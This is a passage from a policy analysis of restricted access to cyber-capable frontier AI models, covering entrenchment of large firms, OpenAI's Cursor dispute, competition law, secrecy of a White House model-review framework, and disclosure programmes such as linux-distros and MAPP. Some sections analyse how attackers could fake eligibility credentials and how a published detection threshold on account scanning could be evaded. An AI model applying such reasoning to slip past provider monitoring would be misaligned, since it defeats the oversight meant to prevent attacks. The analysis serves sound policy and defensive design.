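Restricted access can also favour some companies over others in the same country. Critics worry that it could entrench established companies, making them harder to displace for reasons other than the quality of what they sell. This could happen among a provider's customers, if a large security vendor gets a model that a start-up can't, or among AI developers themselves.

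By September 2026, OpenAI's programme had thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, according to the company's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). But OpenAI doesn't say how many of these organisations are small, and one company may have several workspaces. Without approval rates by company size, the best available approach is to consider how restricted access might entrench large and established companies, and check each possibility against the reported cases.

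### Earlier use of a better model

If a company gets a strong model before its competitors do, it can fix its own software sooner. A security vendor can also use the model to win customers. Axios wrote in June that competitive advantage in cybersecurity used to come largely from talent, data and infrastructure, and now also comes from access to models.

A few months of early access can keep a competitor from winning a customer for years. Suppose an approved vendor gets a new model six months before a rival does, and in the second month uses it to win a three-year contract with a bank. When the rival gets the model, the contract still has 32 months to run, and the rival has to wait until it ends to compete for the bank's business.

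Axios suggested watching whether approved users find flaws and build products that companies without access can't match. The flaws that Anthropic's partners found don't settle this because there is no comparison group. Max Justicz found a severe Linux flaw using an older model with Daybreak Blue, which is evidence against such an advantage. But he wasn't trying to sell a product, and a vendor without the newest model may still lose a sale to one that can advertise it.

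Outsiders can't always tell who got access first. Just before Astra's release, OpenAI said a small group of "alpha testers" would get the model's full cyber abilities (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*). The group included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme, but OpenAI declined to name the companies.

The argument that restricted access entrenches established companies by helping approved vendors win customers would fail if approved and refused vendors of similar size kept winning customers at the same rate. It would be much weaker if approved vendors won customers faster but lost their lead once everyone had the model. Nobody has published figures on either.

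### The fixed cost of meeting security conditions

Some of the costs of qualifying rise more slowly than a company's size. Small and large companies both need single sign-on, managed devices and someone to deal with the provider's questions. In a hypothetical case where this costs a 40-person firm $60,000 a year and a 10,000-person company $600,000, the small firm pays $1,500 per employee and the large company pays $60. The large company probably also has most of these things already.

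OpenAI's uncapped indemnity has a similar effect. A big bank would easily absorb a $2 million claim that could put the 40-person firm out of business.

The conditions are at least partly public, but there are no published figures on what applicants spend to meet them. Individuals have little to do to meet them, and Anthropic accepts other evidence from small testing firms in place of formal accreditation. The burden therefore falls mostly on small organisations that want the more permissive tiers. If these organisations qualified and stayed in the programmes about as often as large ones, the cost would not be much of a barrier.

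Operators of essential services have long lacked the budget, staff and time to improve their defences, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). To address this, OpenAI announced a $1 billion initiative on 3 September and aims for organisations to use the full amount within six months. The initiative starts in the United States and gives priority to water systems, electric grid operators, state and local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers.

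At OpenAI's prices, $1 billion would pay for about 83,000 scans like the $12,000 one described earlier. The real number will be lower, because the money also covers training, technical support and partnerships, and OpenAI doesn't say how much goes to each. It also doesn't say whether it counts subsidised access at list price or at its own computing cost.

Training may matter as much as free credits. OpenAI is running a pilot with MS-ISAC, which shares threat intelligence among thousands of American public bodies, to give an initial group of public-sector and water-system defenders guided help with checking and fixing flaws. It had earlier offered states and utilities affected by attacks on water systems up to $1 million in free credits, along with access and technical help.

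OpenAI also held a meeting of utilities that together serve more than half the US population. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out that this figure only covers the utilities that attended, so it doesn't show how many of them use the model.

The initiative does less to counter entrenchment than its size suggests, because most of the organisations it favours, such as town water utilities, don't compete with large companies. Community banks are an exception, since they compete with the national banks that got Mythos early. Small security vendors aren't on the priority list, and they may face stronger competition if subsidised utilities get used to buying from OpenAI and its partners. The $1 billion is a good answer to the criticism that only rich organisations can defend themselves, but it does little for small companies trying to grow.

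### Selection by size or importance

OpenAI's fourth published factor and Anthropic's 100-million estimate both suggest some preference for organisations whose security affects many other people. A vendor that gets the model because it has many customers can use it to make its product safer, which can attract more customers and strengthen its case for further access.

Still, there is a strong case for protecting the most widely used software first. Open-source code underpins an estimated 70 to 90 per cent of modern software, according to OpenAI's Daybreak website, and small teams with little time or money maintain much of it. When one of those teams fixes a flaw, start-ups and multinationals that use the code all get the fix, and no company can keep it from a rival.

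OpenAI has done some of this work for free. ITPro reported that by the summer more than 30 open-source projects, including cURL, Go and Python, had agreed to join Patch the Planet, which OpenAI runs with the security firm Trail of Bits. According to TechCrunch reporting relayed by The Vanguard USA, an OpenAI researcher said in November that the company was devoting a significant amount of its computing power to open-source software for free. The search that covered 948 potential issues in the Linux kernel cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 each.

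Free patches for open-source software are probably the best way to offset the advantage of early access, because they also reach companies that never applied. They can't fully replace access, because Patch the Planet doesn't cover a small company's own closed-source code and OpenAI decides which projects to help.

Size is also an imperfect measure of an applicant's importance. A provider that selected applicants by how many systems depend on their code would admit some tiny projects and turn away some very large companies, while one that selected by revenue or fame would mostly admit well-known companies. If providers published how many systems depend on their small and large participants, outsiders could see which method is closer to the one they use. Daybreak includes thousands of individuals, which shows that OpenAI doesn't select only by size, though individuals can apply only for Blue.

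### Personal access to decision-makers

Before Anthropic had an application form for Mythos, an organisation that wanted access had to persuade someone. Axios reported two months of behind-the-scenes lobbying for Mythos Preview, with security vendors, researchers and infrastructure operators "scrambling for access".

A large company has an advantage in competing for access because it has lobbyists and probably already knows someone at the provider. Japan's three largest banks took their request for Mythos to the US Treasury Secretary, a meeting few regional banks could get. But Axios didn't identify who lobbied or who succeeded, so its report doesn't establish that lobbying changed which organisations Anthropic picked.

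Application forms make contacts at the provider less valuable, at least if reviewers treat every application alike. One way to check this is to compare the approval rates of applicants who have an account manager there with those of equally qualified applicants who don't.

AI developers may also gain from personal access. On 4 August, the White House presented its framework for reviewing new models at meetings with selected companies. Those that weren't invited remained "in the dark about its contents", according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

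Accounts differ on how exclusive the meetings were. Forlini reported that "a variety of smaller companies" attended alongside the large ones. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the administration generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations. Both accounts can be true if officials invited a few small companies and ignored most of the others, but the claim that only very large companies saw the framework is overstated.

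In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 groups asked for the White House AI framework to be published. They warned that sharing it only with the largest AI companies might entrench those companies' models and lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. They gave no example of a company that had already lost out.

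A review process could favour large and established companies if smaller ones don't know how it works. A start-up about to finish a closed model as strong as OpenAI's, for example, wouldn't know whether to submit it, how to restrict its staff during the review or what release date to promise customers. Semafor reported worries in the industry that companies without a briefing might not volunteer for review because they knew too little about it. Staying out might hurt their standing with the government, since a source told Axios that companies take part to be in its "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

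Most small developers probably lose less than the coalition fears. Makers of open-weight models have nothing to submit, and neither do companies whose closed models are well behind the frontier. The invited companies mainly gained some knowledge of the procedure and a chance to comment on it, since the framework left its main terms vague.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework. If it wins, outsiders may be able to see whether the rules favour the companies that saw them first. The coalition's argument would also be weaker if officials gave the same briefing to any developer that asked.

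### A provider's power over customers that compete with it

OpenAI sells its own security tools and also supplies models to companies that sell theirs. It refers these companies to its partner programme because of the ban on using Daybreak in customer-facing products. OpenAI promises partners a chance to "create differentiated offerings" (*Daybreak Defense Network*). Companies outside the programme can't build these offerings, which is partly why they are different.

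The ban has a good safety reason, because OpenAI would not know who was using the model if an approved vendor could pass it on to customers. Partners avoid passing it on by building it into a product with limited tasks and selected outputs, or by having their own trained staff operate it. SecurityBrief UK noted that direct access stays with the partner in this arrangement.

OpenAI has much more discretion over who becomes a partner than it needs for that purpose. Its first 28 partners were mostly big vendors and consultancies. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were also launch partners of Anthropic's Glasswing, so these established companies had early access from both providers. They may have been chosen because their products protect so many people, but their early access puts start-ups that compete with them at a disadvantage.

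Several vendors on the partner list sell products that overlap with OpenAI's own, which is the best evidence that OpenAI isn't simply shutting out its competitors. But these vendors bring OpenAI thousands of customers, and a small rival would bring very few. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI published its conditions and then admitted small vendors that met them, including some whose products compete directly with Daybreak.

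#### Cursor

The clearest case of a provider deciding to cut off a competitor comes from outside security and involves Cursor, a coding tool that lets programmers choose among models from several companies. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's parent company on 14 August 2026. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX wanted a coding agent that could compete with products such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

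Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would end Cursor's access on 12 November and wouldn't supply future models, including Astra, in the meantime. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) gives distrust as the reason. It says that after Elon Musk bought Twitter, Twitter broke its contract with OpenAI, and that Musk admitted under oath that his AI company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI are now both part of SpaceX. OpenAI could cancel its contract with Cursor for a limited time after Cursor changed owners.

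Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". He also said OpenAI's models served only about 5 per cent of Cursor's user traffic (IBTimes Australia, *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*). Users could still have connected their own OpenAI accounts or gone through a cloud service. The market research firm IDC nevertheless concluded that OpenAI's withdrawal turned model access into "a competitive instrument" (*OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding*, 2026).

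The cutoff never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended access temporarily, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX that keeps its models in the tool, now called Grok Build, and adds the GPT-6 family, including Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* describes stronger protections in the agreement on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. OpenAI didn't explain why it changed its mind. TechCrunch suggested that OpenAI didn't want to give up such a popular tool while trying to raise revenue before going public, but Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* stresses that this is unconfirmed.

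OpenAI's complaint about past breaches was specific and seems to have been at least part of the reason for the decision. IDC's reading is also plausible, because the decision would have hurt a direct competitor of Codex. Evidence of how OpenAI treats customers that broke its terms but don't compete with it could distinguish the two explanations, but no such comparison is public.

The reversal suggests that contract terms were enough to address OpenAI's concern, so OpenAI may not have needed to threaten a cutoff. It also shows that a provider has limited power over a customer that is one of the world's most valuable companies. A small vendor that lost access in the same way would have much less bargaining power, and if it had lost a restricted cyber model, its users couldn't get around this by connecting their own accounts.

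### What competition law could do

American law generally lets a company choose its customers. Section 2 of the Sherman Act prohibits a company from gaining or keeping a monopoly by unfair means, but courts rarely treat a refusal to deal with a competitor as unfair.

The main exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985). One company owned three of the four ski areas in Aspen, Colorado, and for years it had sold a joint ticket with Highlands, the owner of the fourth. It then ended the arrangement and refused to sell Highlands its lift tickets, even at the full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict for Highlands because the larger company had given up sales and annoyed its own customers without a good business reason, apparently to weaken a rival.

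The Court kept that exception narrow in *Trinko* (2004). A law firm complained that Verizon, which owned the local telephone network, gave poor service to competing phone companies that used it. The Court rejected the claim and placed *Aspen Skiing* "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. Verizon shared its network only because a telecommunications law required it to. The justices also worried that forced sharing would discourage investment and leave judges to set prices and terms.

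*Aspen Skiing* is little help to an applicant that a provider turns down at the first attempt, because the applicant has no earlier arrangement to point to. Cursor, which had been an OpenAI customer for almost four years, was closer to Highlands' position. But Cursor's users could still have paid OpenAI directly, whereas Highlands couldn't buy its rival's tickets at any price. OpenAI also had a stated reason and a contractual right to end the arrangement.

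European law gives an applicant more grounds to challenge a refusal. Article 102 of the EU treaty prohibits a dominant company from abusing its position. *Bronner* (1998) concerned a newspaper that wanted to use a larger rival's delivery network. Under that ruling, a refusal is abusive only if access is indispensable, the refusal would probably eliminate all competition from the company refused, and there is no objective justification for it. Few applicants could show that any single cyber model was indispensable, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer strong ones.

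In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice relaxed the requirement that access be indispensable. Google had refused to make Android Auto, which puts phone apps on a car's screen, work with an app from the energy company Enel X for finding and booking charging points, and Italy's competition authority fined it about €102 million. The Court held that the requirement does not apply if the dominant company developed its platform for other companies' apps as well as its own. It can be enough that access would make the app more attractive to consumers.

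Under the judgment, Google could justify refusing access if it had no template (a standard software frame) for that type of app and giving access would endanger the platform's integrity or security. If a template could be made safely, Google would have to develop it within a reasonable time and could charge an appropriate fee.

A refused security vendor could argue that OpenAI's partner programme is equivalent to such a template, because OpenAI already lets partners offer more than 35 products and services that limit what the end customer can do with the model. OpenAI could still refuse to hand over the unrestricted model, but it might have to explain why a rival couldn't have the limited version. It would probably answer that it built its Cyber models for vetted defenders and never opened them to outside products in general. A new case would have to settle whether a restricted model counts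 as an open platform.

The provider's safety argument is also broader than the one in the Android Auto case, because it concerns attacks on strangers as well as the security of its own platform. An older judgment, *Hilti* (1991), suggests a court might still reject it. A maker of nail guns said it had shut out rivals' nails for safety, and the court held that public authorities enforce product safety and that it isn't a dominant company's job to do so on its own initiative. A provider could fairly respond that it is limiting its own product, and that no authority yet sets rules for who may use a frontier model.

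### What a refused applicant would have to prove

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's position | Monopoly power, usually with a market share well above half | Dominance, which courts normally presume from a share of 50 per cent |
| The refusal | Usually, that the provider ended a profitable arrangement at a short-term cost to itself in order to harm competition | That access is indispensable, or that the provider opened the platform to others and access would make the applicant's product more attractive |
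| The harm | Harm to competition, not just to the applicant | An effect on competition, even if the applicant stays in business |
| The provider's answer | A legitimate business reason, such as security | An objective justification, which the provider has to support |

Market power would be the hardest part to prove. The applicant would want the market defined narrowly, perhaps as models that write advanced exploits with few refusals. The provider would want it to include rivals' models and open-weight ones. It could point to Hugging Face, which turned to an open Chinese model when Anthropic's models refused to help during the July attack. But Hugging Face had no better choice at the time, so its experience doesn't prove the open model was a good substitute.

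Suppose OpenAI turns down the 40-person security firm from the earlier example for the partner programme. To challenge the decision, the firm would need to find a partner of similar size and security, show that it lost clients because it lacked the model, and answer OpenAI's safety reasons. OpenAI doesn't promise to give reasons, so the firm may not know what to answer. In an American lawsuit, it would normally need plausible facts before a judge let it demand OpenAI's internal records. In Europe, it could complain to a competition authority, which can demand documents itself.

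Competition law is also poorly suited to government decisions. If the US government ordered a provider to exclude a company, the provider could cite the order in its defence. American antitrust law also generally shields companies from liability for lobbying the government, even when they hope to disadvantage a competitor, so it would do little to restrain companies lobbying for places on the trusted partner list.

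Challenging a refusal can also take years. Enel X asked Google for access in 2018, and the Court of Justice ruled more than six years later. By comparison, open-weight models have recently taken 4 to 7 months to catch up with restricted ones on cyber tasks. Courts and authorities can order temporary access in urgent cases, but they need strong evidence. For most small firms, it would be more practical help to be told, when they are refused, which condition they failed to meet.

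## Whether publishing the criteria would help attackers

The usual argument against telling applicants more is that attackers would read it too. The strength of this argument depends on what a provider or government would publish, because "the criteria" can mean five different things, and an attacker would use each differently.

### Five meanings of "the criteria"

| What could be public | How someone could exploit it | Case for secrecy |
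|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | An adversary learns which attacks the tests miss | Strong for the tests, weak for a general description |
| Eligibility conditions | An applicant fakes whatever the conditions ask for | Depends on what faking costs |
| Detection methods | An approved user misuses the model without setting off an alarm | Strong |
| List of those admitted | A thief picks an account to steal | Moderate, and weaker for famous companies |
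| Reasons for each decision | A refused attacker corrects the application and tries again | Weak if the reason is a published condition |

OpenAI publishes the two conditions for its Critical level, so a threshold can be public even if some of the tests behind it aren't. Trump's executive order classified both the government's threshold and its benchmarking process, and officials share the threshold with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Hickok (2026) explains in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that the secrecy stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. That is a good reason to hide the individual tests, but not a general description such as "can break into a well-protected system without human help", which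 gives an adversary no clue about the tests.

Applicants can't exploit a threshold, because it measures the model and not them. A developer could try to make a model score just below the threshold to avoid the federal review, but the review is voluntary, so the developer can, at least formally, decline it.

Detection methods are the clearest case for secrecy. Suppose a provider flags any account that scans more than 50 outside addresses in an hour. If it publishes that number, an attacker will scan 49, which only slows him down. The provider can still tell customers that it monitors them, what records it keeps and what conduct will get them suspended. Honest customers need this information, and it doesn't show an attacker what the monitoring misses.

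Publishing the list of approved users would help a different group of attackers, those who want to steal access rather than apply for it. A ten-person firm might become a target as soon as it appeared on the list. Microsoft and Cisco are already targets, and providers have named them as partners without obvious harm. Individuals also have a claim to privacy. A provider could avoid most of these problems by publishing totals of approved users by organisation size, sector and country, which would show whether it favours large organisations without naming the small ones.

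Secrecy about the list does more harm when officials help choose who is on it, because they could use the list to punish companies. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned of "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. He had some grounds for concern, because the Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic has sued to overturn the label.

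Explaining a refusal to an applicant is mostly harmless if the conditions are public. An attacker who is told that his company registration has expired learns nothing about the rules that he couldn't have read beforehand. If the conditions are secret, he could file several applications and work out the rules from the reasons for each refusal. Some reasons are sensitive even if the conditions are public. For example, telling someone that he was refused because his payment card is linked to an earlier attack will teach him to use another card.

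### When faking pays

The argument that publication would help attackers is most serious for eligibility conditions. Computer scientists study the problem as strategic classification, after a 2016 paper of that name by Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and Wootters. In their model, one player announces a rule for sorting people. The people being sorted see the rule and change whatever it measures if they would gain more than they lose by changing. The rule's designer should expect this and choose a rule that still works after people have adapted to it.

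For access to an AI model, an applicant who cares only about the payoff will fake a condition when:

(chance of approval with the fake − chance without it) × value of access > cost of the fake

If access is worth $50,000 to an attacker and a fake credential raises his chance of approval from 10 to 60 per cent (these numbers are invented), his expected gain from the fake is 0.5 × $50,000 = $25,000. He would profit from faking a job title if the supporting website and business cards cost $100, but not from faking a two-year public record of fixing software flaws if that cost $100,000.

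How much publishing the criteria would help depends on the attacker. At a cost of $100,000 and a one-in-two chance of success, faking the two-year record is worthwhile only if access is worth more than $200,000. A ransomware gang that expects to make $1 million with the model would gain $500,000 on average before that cost, and could easily afford it. Expensive conditions therefore work much better against small-time criminals than against rich gangs or intelligence services, which identity checks also struggle to stop.

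Penalties raise the expected cost of faking. If the attacker with the false job title has a 30 per cent chance of getting caught and would then owe $100,000, his expected cost rises from $100 to $30,100, and faking no longer pays. This works only if the provider can find him and make him pay, so someone who applies under a stolen identity can ignore the penalty.

### What secrecy adds

Publishing the criteria can help attackers only if it tells them something they don't already know. Most conditions for security work are easy to guess even if they are kept secret. Anyone would expect a provider to consider an applicant's employer and track record.

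Suppose the same attacker thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a particular condition matters. Faking it is then worth a fifth of $25,000 to him on average, or $5,000. Once the provider publishes the condition, he knows faking it is worth the full $25,000.

| Cost of the fake | If the condition is secret | If the condition is public |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | He fakes it | He fakes it |
| $10,000 | He doesn't | He fakes it |
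| $100,000 | He doesn't | He doesn't |

Publishing the criteria changes what the attacker does only if faking a qualification costs between $5,000 and $25,000. Secrecy would deter him from spending $100 on a fake job title only if he thought the title had less than a 0.4 per cent chance of mattering. A condition this cheap to fake is a bad one, and hiding it barely helps.

Publishing the conditions in the middle row would help attackers, so a provider that publishes has to accept this or replace those conditions with ones that are harder to fake. But publication helps attackers less as they get better at guessing the conditions, and they can learn from experience. For example, Anthropic lets rejected cyber applicants try again after seven days.

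Secrecy also leads honest applicants to misjudge what is required, so they may leave out the document that would have persuaded the reviewer. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), Ghalme and colleagues worked out conditions under which hiding a rule makes decisions less accurate than publishing one designed to withstand gaming.

### Which conditions survive publication

A condition still works after it is published if it is hard to fake but easy for the intended users to meet. A job title on a form fails this test, and so does an uploaded letter of permission from a system's owner, which anyone can forge. The letter becomes much better evidence if the provider confirms it with the owner, using contact details it found independently, because an attacker would then need the owner's cooperation.

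Conditions that take time are useful because money can't easily speed them up. Anthropic's route for small testing firms requires a year of company registration. An attacker who registers a company as soon as he reads this requirement will wait longer than open-weight models have recently taken to catch up with frontier models on cyber tasks. By the time he qualifies, he could probably download a model as good as the one he wanted. He could instead buy a dormant company several years old, so the provider should also check that the firm did some work in that time.

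A public record of finding and fixing flaws is harder to obtain, but AI may be making it cheaper. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel cost about $1,270 for each potential flaw. If an attacker could match that with a model he already has, ten potential flaws would cost $12,700, well under the $25,000 he expects to gain. Counting discoveries is therefore a weaker test than it was a few years ago. A two-year record, with maintainers who remember working with the applicant, is still hard to produce quickly.

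Some conditions are safe to publish because they aren't used to judge an applicant's intentions. OpenAI's hardware-key rule, for instance, protects approved accounts just as well when attackers know about it.

Expensive conditions also exclude honest newcomers. An experienced researcher already has her two-year record and pays nothing more for it, but a recent graduate would have to build one. If access is also worth $50,000 to the graduate, she, like the attacker, would have to spend $100,000 to gain $25,000, so she will give up too. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2019), Milli, Miller, Dragan and Hardt similarly found that when an institution makes its rule stricter to resist gaming, qualified people have to spend more to get through, and disadvantaged groups can bear more of that burden.

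Tiers can reduce the problem because a less powerful model is worth less to an attacker. If access to a lower tier is worth only $2,000 to him and a fake raises his chances by the same 50 points, he gains $1,000 on average. Any condition that costs more than that to fake will deter him, and the graduate may well be able to afford to meet it. A provider can therefore publish easy conditions for its weaker tiers without much risk.

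### The government's reasons in August

The government has been much more secretive than the providers. Trump's order didn't classify the voluntary framework for reviewing models, and policymakers had expected to see its details. A White House official told Axios that the details being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". That remark doesn't explain why officials wanted to withhold them.

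The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported two defences of the secrecy: national security, and that the framework would keep changing. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, the White House has also argued that parts of the evaluation must stay secret because the tests could contain classified information.

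The argument about tests is sound but applies only to the tests. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepted that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but told the Daily Signal, "There is no good reason to hide how the program works." The second defence is weak because OpenAI often revises its public help pages, and a government can date each version just as easily. Participating companies need to know about changes anyway.

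Officials also told AI companies that they would hold a public event later in August to promote the framework, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. It's hard to see how they could promote a document that was too dangerous to describe. A Semafor columnist suggested a more mundane explanation for the secrecy, that the government hadn't yet worked out how to evaluate the models and so had little to hide. If so, publishing the framework would embarrass the government but wouldn't help attackers much.

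The practical benefit of secrecy for officials is probably flexibility. They can treat an unusual model or customer differently without having to explain why.

### Export controls as a precedent

Michelle De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, gave the most detailed reply to the government in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). De Mooy accepts that officials may reasonably review powerful models before release and keep some technical details secret, but points out that US export controls have for decades published unclassified limits, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a computer chip. Companies could work out whether the rules applied to them, while the government kept its assessment methods classified.

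De Mooy wants the same split for AI and proposes five questions that a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer:

1. What makes a model covered? Officials should publish the kinds of capability that count, the standard of evidence, and how the NSA's director decides.
2. How long can a review last? It should have a maximum length, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power.
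3. Who decides which organisations get access, and by what criteria? In August roughly 100 organisations had access, with no published conditions.
4. What can a developer do about a wrong decision? It should get a written explanation, a way to have the restriction lifted, and an appeal to a different authority.
5. What will the public learn, and when? At a minimum, officials should publish yearly figures on reviews and their outcomes, and announce restrictions promptly with a reason.

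A government could answer all five questions without publishing any tests or detection methods, so the answers would help an attacker very little. The answer to the third would help most, because it concerns eligibility conditions that an applicant might fake. How much the government could safely publish about those conditions would depend on how hard they are to fake.

The comparison with export controls is good, but nobody has a measure of how well a model can hack that is as simple as the length of an encryption key. The usual substitute is the amount of computation used in training. A previous federal threshold was 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵. De Mooy admits that developers can stay under such a threshold with more efficient methods, or make a model more capable afterwards with relatively cheap extra training, and would therefore use it only to decide which models deserve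 a closer look.

Companies also design products around published limits. In 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips that could exchange data at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and Nvidia made a version for China, the A800, that exchanged data at 400. The government tightened its rules a year later. The original limit partly worked as it should, since the A800 did exchange data more slowly, but officials have to keep updating a public threshold.

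De Mooy also overstates the protection export controls give companies by listing them among the fields where explanations and appeals are standard. The Commerce Secretary's June letter to Anthropic relied on export controls and gave no explanation. The published limits in export control law are a good precedent for AI, but the same law also lets officials act without any published limits.

### The coalition's demand and the October refusal

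The 28 groups that wrote to Trump on 9 September, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, accepted that the government may have legitimate reasons to withhold parts of the framework for confidentiality or national security. They argued that the government still has "an unequivocal duty" to disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They also wanted Congress to have the full framework while it works on its own AI rules.

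Publishing the standards and requirements would mostly tell developers when and how officials will review their models. "Operational details" is a vaguer term and could include information useful to an attacker, such as how officials store a model during a review. The groups didn't say which details they would keep secret or discuss how attackers might use a published framework. Their demand would be more convincing if they had, although it is hard to be specific when no framework has been published.

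Gold's report on the letter includes no reply from the White House. The closest thing to an official answer came through a freedom-of-information lawsuit that Protect Democracy filed on 1 September. The group's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) requested the framework's text, participants, legal authority and terms of participation. The government soon sent 132 pages of records, but Marcus judged in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that they revealed the framework only "very partly".

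On 30 October the government refused to release anything more, despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld them all. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list of the records and its reasons:

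| Records | Pages | Main reasons for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law, internal deliberation |
| A draft of the executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | National security, the same cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

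The business reason for hiding the partners' names is the most persuasive. Officials say they drew the names from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted, and a company wouldn't want its rivals to know who its customers are. This justifies withholding the names, but not the conditions for getting onto the partner list.

The reasons for withholding the framework are weaker. The exemption for internal deliberation mainly protects the discussion that leads to a decision, but officials had finished the framework and presented it to companies within days. The 2015 cybersecurity law chiefly protects information about threats that companies share with the government, which doesn't seem to include a review process. The national security exemption applies only to classified material, and Trump's order didn't classify the framework. Officials may have classified it later, but it is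 unclear whether the company staff who saw it on 4 August had security clearances.

None of the reasons Bot Mutiny describes is specifically about attackers using the rules to gain access. The government said disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", which might include that danger, but it also claimed that it couldn't safely release any part of the 60 pages. That is hard to believe of a seven-page framework, which must contain at least some ordinary procedure, such as whom a developer should contact.

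The list of records also weakens the White House's claim that it grants no permission for releases. The government describes the 28 messages as identifying trusted partners "cleared" for early access to a covered model. The messages run from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6, to 17 September, more than two months after that model's public release, so officials were still telling companies which customers could have early access well after the June emergency. The list doesn't show which models the messages covered or whether officials turned anyone down.

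## What a published eligibility standard would contain

Some organisations already publish the conditions under which outsiders can get sensitive material. Three of them share undisclosed software flaws or human genetic data, and their records show which rules work. Their mistakes are harder to undo than a model provider's, because they can't take back information they have shared, while a provider can cut off a customer's access.

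### Three existing systems

Linux-distros is a private mailing list where researchers report security flaws to the makers of Linux distributions, the versions of Linux that people install, such as Debian, so that they can prepare fixes before the public finds out. The developer who runs the list, known as Solar Designer, also decides who may join. *Accepting new members to (linux-)distros lists* (Solar Designer, 2017) requires an applicant to make an actively maintained Unix-like system, have users outside its own organisation, and have at least a year's public record of fixing security flaws. Someone already on the list, or long active in the community, must also vouch for the applicant.

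Applicants to the linux-distros mailing list post their requests in public, where anyone can comment. When an employee of a large Chinese cloud company asked how to join, Solar Designer (2023) pointed to the same conditions and told them to post a request (*How can I join the linux-distros mailing list and become a representative*). Solar Designer gave reasons for refusals even before he formally wrote down the conditions. In *Request for linux-distros list membership*, Roland (2014) thanked him for his "fair reasoning" in turning down the Qlustar distribution and said he might reapply when it met more of the criteria.

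A common objection is that private lists leak. Obenour (2023), in *linux-distros membership application of openEuler*, quotes a participant in a discussion of a Chinese distribution's application, who cited a Linux kernel developer's view that every early-notice list should be treated as public. But the best-documented failure of 2026 came from outside the membership. On 7 May the list received a report of Dirty Frag, a flaw that let an ordinary user take control of a Linux machine. Members were supposed to have five days to prepare, but the details became public after about four hours. The Record's *Dirty Frag Linux kernel hit by second major bug* reported that an unrelated person had published an exploit. Open Source For You's *Public Linux Code Commits Trigger Early Dirty Frag Disclosure* traced the disclosure to a developer who had studied public changes to the kernel's code, which no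 membership rule could have prevented.

Openwall, the project that hosts the list, publishes a log of every report. The log lists 139 reports from January to October 2026, with a median of 6.73 days between the private report and the public one. The longest delay, nearly 58 days, was for a report that the public announcement called "AI slop". Outsiders can also see from the log when members overran the 14-day maximum. One Linux flaw due for release on 31 March did not reach the public list until 7 May.

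The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) tells security companies about flaws shortly before releasing the monthly patches, so that their products can block attacks sooner. Microsoft requires partners to sell products or services that protect its customers, write their own protections, sign a non-disclosure agreement and show that they can keep the data safe. Companies that sell attack tools, including penetration testing tools, can't join. New partners get 6 or 24 hours' notice, and experienced ones can get five days. Partners must report back 10 and 30 days after each release, and Microsoft can suspend or expel those that don't meet its requirements.

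Microsoft gives partners only six hours' notice and no sample attack code if they are in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government. The restriction applies to whole countries, but Microsoft states the risk it is worried about, so a company can work out in advance which tier it can reach.

Microsoft's *MAPP Criteria* describes the conditions as "objective, measurable, and tailored", yet Microsoft still decides on membership in its "sole discretion". Microsoft also lists its partners by name. The program's clearest known failure led Microsoft to remove Hangzhou DPTech, a Chinese security company, in 2012 for breaching the non-disclosure agreement (Microsoft, *MAPP update taking action to decrease risk of information disclosure*). The agreement gave Microsoft a reason to expel the company, but only after confidential data had leaked.

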